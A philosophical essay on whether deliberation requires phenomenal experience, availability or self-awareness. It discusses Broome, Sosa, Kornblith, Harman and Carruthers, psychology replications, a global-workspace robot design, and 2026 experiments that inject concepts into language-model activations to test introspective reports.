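Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what a mental state feels like, such as the feeling of seeing red. Availability, or access consciousness, is the rest of the mind's ability to use a state. If a woman's belief that rain is coming can affect her plans, speech and memory all at once, its content is available. Self-awareness here means awareness of one's own attitudes. The woman has it if she knows not only that rain is coming but also that she believes it is.

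Information can probably be available to an agent without experience or self-awareness. A robot could send a camera reading to every part of its program without representing that it had the reading and, as far as anyone can tell, without feeling anything. Broome's shopper, who intends to go shopping on Thursday but has temporarily forgotten, has an intention without being aware of it. An agent deliberates from considerations it has in view, and "in view" suggests availability more than experience or self-awareness.

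### Reasoning as something a person does

Broome confines his account to conscious reasoning, although he thinks unconscious reasoning probably exists. He is interested in reasoning as something a person does. On his account, someone who reasons consciously from her intention to attend a conference must be conscious of the intention's type as well as its content, though she need not put either into words.

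Reasoning may not have to be conscious to count as an act. In the *Précis*, Broome argues that following a rule is enough. He also denies that a reasoner needs a belief about which attitudes she ought to have. His argument therefore seems to require only that whatever applies the rule has access to the content and type of her attitudes. A program that stores each sentence with a mark for "belief" or "intention" provides this access.

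Ernest Sosa holds that "our rational nature is most fully manifest" in judgements a person consciously endorses (quoted in Kornblith, 2019). In *Our Rational Nature*, Kornblith illustrates the view with a walk across campus, during which he thinks about what to teach next semester while steering around students who are looking at their phones. Sosa would call the beliefs that guide Kornblith's steps merely functional. On Sosa's view, Kornblith's rationality shows in his thoughts about what to teach, where he considers reasons as reasons and is responsible for what he concludes. This view requires self-awareness, because a person cannot endorse a judgement without knowing that she has made it.

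Kornblith objects that conscious deliberation contains only a sketch of an argument. When he is deciding what to teach, three topics come to mind, and he rejects one because a colleague has just taught it. All three are sensible, although many others would have been poor choices. If the three had come to mind at random, even a careful choice among them would probably not have been a good one. Some process he did not notice must have selected them, so the rationality of his conscious choice depends on unconscious processes.

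A defender of Sosa can fill in the missing steps with premises the person would accept if asked. Kornblith replies that accepting an argument afterwards does not show that it produced the belief. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, a man sees a candle in a mirror and believes it is in front of him. The man might explain his belief by saying that things are normally where they appear to be. But young children and animals make the same mistake without having the concepts of appearance and reality, so they cannot have used that premise. The man probably did not use it either.

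Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, doubts that people are ever conscious of the activity of reasoning, as opposed to its intermediate and final results. When the woman at the door thinks that she will be walking home in the rain, she is conscious of a result, but not of the reasoning that led her to it from the forecast and her working hours. The words in her head may be an imagined discussion of her reasons rather than the process that produced the decision.

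If Harman is right, requiring people to be aware of the process itself would rule out nearly all human deliberation, much more than requiring only that some of its results be available to consciousness.

### The evidence from people

Harman cites experiments with simulated trials. Participants first gave their opinions on general questions, such as how reliable a certain kind of eyewitness identification is, and then considered a difficult case that depended partly on those questions. They disagreed about the verdict, but each was very confident in their own, and their opinions on the general questions had shifted. These results fit a process that adjusts many beliefs to one another at once better than they fit the orderly argument a juror might give. They are evidence of unconscious reasoning only if such adjustment counts as reasoning, and Broome would count it as reasoning only if it followed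 a rule.

People also misreport what influenced them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, 52 people chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it.

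Some of the other research that Kornblith cites has held up poorly. He refers to a 1996 paper by John Bargh and colleagues on the effects of reading words such as "rude" or "polite". Another experiment in that paper found that words about old age made people walk more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2012 with 120 people and automatic timing, and found no effect. Kornblith also mentions that the smell of a room may influence moral judgements. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of disgust and moral judgement and found an effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

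These failures weaken the claim that irrelevant influences are everywhere. They weaken Kornblith's main point less, which is that people can sincerely give reasons that did not influence them. But a false explanation does not show that someone deliberated unconsciously, since being drawn to the pair on the right is not deliberation.

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues tested unconscious deliberation more directly in 2006. People read about four cars, one of which had the most good features. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes while others solved anagrams. When the descriptions were long, the people who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often, and the researchers concluded that complex choices benefit from unconscious thought. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a large replication in 2015 with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable,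 and found no advantage. They also reviewed earlier experiments and found the advantage only in small ones. Even a real advantage would not have shown that people deliberate unconsciously, because the distracted people could have formed an opinion while they were reading.

The evidence for unconscious arithmetic is also weak. In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues showed a subtraction such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye and changing patterns to the other, which kept people from consciously seeing the subtraction. People then read out the correct answer slightly faster than other numbers. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found generally weak evidence for this effect. They also found no support for the original claim that the effect occurred with subtraction but not addition.

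The experiment with 50-millisecond flashes suggests that people can take a single step such as modus ponens without noticing one of the premises. There is no reliable evidence that they can weigh a complicated decision, or do a calculation with several steps, entirely without awareness.

### Whether decisions are ever conscious

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Harman. In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), he argues that even the results of reasoning, such as decisions and judgements, are always unconscious. He bases this on two leading theories of consciousness, which he explains to Ayan in *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*.

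According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene developed, a state is conscious if it is in working memory and therefore available to other functions, such as speech and decision-making. Carruthers thinks only contents with a sensory element can enter working memory. *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking* explains that the brain broadcasts a content to these other functions only when attention is directed at sensory areas. The concepts "golden" and "beach" can enter consciousness as parts of a mental picture of a palm tree on a golden beach, but an abstract thought cannot enter on its own. When the woman says to herself "I'll take the umbrella", she is conscious of a sentence in her inner voice, which Carruthers distinguishes from the decision itself.

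Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious if the person is directly aware of being in it, without interpreting herself. Carruthers argues that people learn what they have decided by interpreting their inner speech and mental images, much as they interpret what other people say. If self-knowledge used a separate mechanism, he argues, some disorders should damage it while leaving the understanding of other minds intact, or the reverse. He says researchers have not found this pattern. In autism and schizophrenia, for example, both abilities tend to be affected.

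Wu, in *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, notes that Carruthers's claims conflict with the natural view that explicit reasoning operates directly on beliefs. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers fails to establish that people never consciously decide. One could object that saying "I'll take the umbrella" can itself be the decision, if the speaker then treats the matter as settled. Carruthers could answer that the sentence settles the matter only because she also unconsciously intends to do what she tells herself.

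Carruthers thinks people can act freely even when their decisions are unconscious, because he takes acting freely to mean acting for one's own reasons, conscious or not. He also accepts that conscious reflection affects behaviour. If he is right, people still deliberate, but their decisions are unconscious, and inner speech and images are only the conscious parts of the process.

### Attention and control

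Montemayor (2019), in *Inferential Integrity and Attention*, looks for a position between philosophers who count only conscious reasoning as inference and those who also count many automatic processes. Montemayor defines inference as a mental action that the agent controls. The agent controls it through attention, which selects information relevant to the agent's goals and suppresses the rest.

This kind of control need not be conscious. For example, racial bias can guide someone's attention so that they mistake a tool for a gun. Montemayor thinks the person controls this process unconsciously and is responsible for the result. If so, Sosa's argument from responsibility would require control but not self-awareness. Critics can still reasonably doubt whether people control a bias they neither notice nor want.

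Montemayor also argues that experience alone cannot explain the ability to infer. Someone may feel sure that she can hit a home run and still be unable to. Likewise, feeling that a conclusion follows does not guarantee the ability to draw conclusions from premises. This is a good argument that experience is not enough, but it doesn't show that experience is unnecessary. To show that, Montemayor relies on evidence of unconscious guidance in people and of inference in animals.

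Language models also have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of later ones. Attention in Montemayor's sense belongs to the whole agent and serves its goals, so the shared name is no evidence that language models infer.

### Availability and self-awareness in a machine

An engineer could build a global workspace into Pettit's robot. Suppose the robot has separate modules for vision, battery monitoring, memory, planning, movement and speech. At first, vision connects only to movement, so seeing a fallen cylinder makes the robot lift it and has no other effect.

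The engineer adds a workspace with room for one item. Vision submits "cylinder 3 is down", and the battery monitor submits "5 per cent left". The two messages compete for the space, and the workspace sends the more urgent one to every module. If the battery message wins, the planner postpones the lift, movement slows down, memory records the problem, and the speech module can explain the delay. The engineer can test whether the workspace causes these changes by cutting its outgoing connections. If it does, the robot should still lift cylinders but stop planning around its battery or talking about it.

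A machine need not have the restriction that Carruthers finds in people. The planner could submit "intention: raise cylinder 3" without any picture or sound attached. So even if Carruthers is right that people have no conscious decisions, a machine could have decisions that are conscious in the sense of being available.

A language model's written reasoning is similarly available to every later step, but the text can hold many sentences, so they do not have to compete for space. The internal workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude models may match the theory more closely.

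Higher-order theories would require the robot to represent its own states without inferring them from its behaviour. If the robot watched its arm move and inferred that it must intend to raise cylinder 3, it would know its intention only as an outside observer might. It would come closer to meeting the requirement if its planner recorded "I intend to raise cylinder 3" whenever it formed that intention. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar distinction between programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

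Programmers can build this ability into a planning agent, but nobody builds it into a language model, so researchers have to test whether it has emerged in training.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concepts planted in their activations. To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

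The visible text was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected a concept, so the model could not use it to detect an injection. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

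Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred that state by reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, as higher-order theories demand, and not just translate the state into words. A model biased toward saying "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" without any such representation. Whether it notices an unexpected thought is a harder question to answer correctly, because a bias toward "love" does not produce a "yes". Lindsey regards success on this question as only indirect evidence of such a representation, and makes no claim about whether the models have experiences.

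A planted concept might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, where planting a concept raised the score for "yes" just as much on factual questions whose answer was no. Lindsey found no such effect in Claude.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models and also found some bias of this kind. In one setting, Qwen3 said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often in the same setting, so the bias does not explain all of those reports.

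The models often detected that something had happened without identifying what it was. When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect a disturbance and then make up its content. They see a parallel with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that training affects these reports. Before its later training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the researchers had injected one. The trained version made no false claims but missed most injections. When the researchers removed the part of its activations associated with refusing requests, it detected far more of them.

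| Model | Reported a thought after an injection (%) | Also named it correctly (%) | Reported a thought without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, best layers | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3% |

A model's denial is also weak evidence. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

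### Noticing something odd or knowing one's own mind

Singh and colleagues propose that models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably tell these trials from those with injected thoughts.

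Even a model that could tell when its activations had been altered might not be introspecting in the sense Singh and colleagues have in mind. A simple rule could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold, without anything in the system representing its own states as such. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence of a separate internal process that represents the model's other states.

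Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt, or nowhere, and the model had to identify the position or answer "none". A bias towards answering "yes" would not help a model identify the right position. Three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters were right 44 to 66 per cent of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. When there was no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials.

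Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of components, one that affects whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position. When they redirected the second group towards a different word, that word's position usually became the most frequent answer. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and does not merely translate that change into an answer. Singh and colleagues could accept all these findings and still say that the components respond to a change without representing it as a change in the model's own state.

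A state can also influence a model that does not report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states associated with pain into models. The states changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still detect them at the point where the answer formed. A model could be trained to name them without error. Without such training, the models reported them no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Such a state does not make the model self-aware, and the results do not show whether the state feels like anything.

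These experiments mostly concern isolated concepts, whereas deliberation involves beliefs and intentions. Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant because it asked Claude about an intention. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in the activations before the word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. Claude's reply evidently depended on its earlier internal states and not just on the text, though the intention it claimed came from the experimenter.

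### What follows for deliberation

If the contents used in deliberation need only be available, some machines already meet that condition. A belief-desire-intention agent has its beliefs and goals available when it compares options, and a reasoning model has its written steps available when it chooses an action. Failing an introspection test would not count against either. To deliberate, they would still have to use those contents as premises. The woman whose gloom makes her believe the streets are wet might have both premises in mind, but she would not be reasoning from them.

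If deliberation needs self-awareness, a planning agent can still qualify, because its programmers can make it record each intention as it forms. Language models would qualify only sometimes, and perhaps not at all on Singh and colleagues' stricter standard. People would have difficulty too, since they are often wrong about why they chose something, and Carruthers would say that they know their own decisions only by interpretation. It would be more reasonable to require an agent to know what it has concluded than to know how it reached that conclusion.

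If deliberation requires experience, none of these tests can settle whether a machine deliberates. A robot might abandon a plan when it stopped believing one of the plan's premises, report its intentions correctly and resist a planted conclusion, but it would not be deliberating if it felt nothing. Broome's and Sosa's arguments do not establish a requirement this strong. Someone might defend it with Keshet's demand that an agent's mental states mean something to the agent itself, if such meaning depends on feeling. An engineer who accepted the requirement could copy every mechanism of human deliberation and still not know whether her machine deliberates, unless she also had a theory of which physical systems have experiences.
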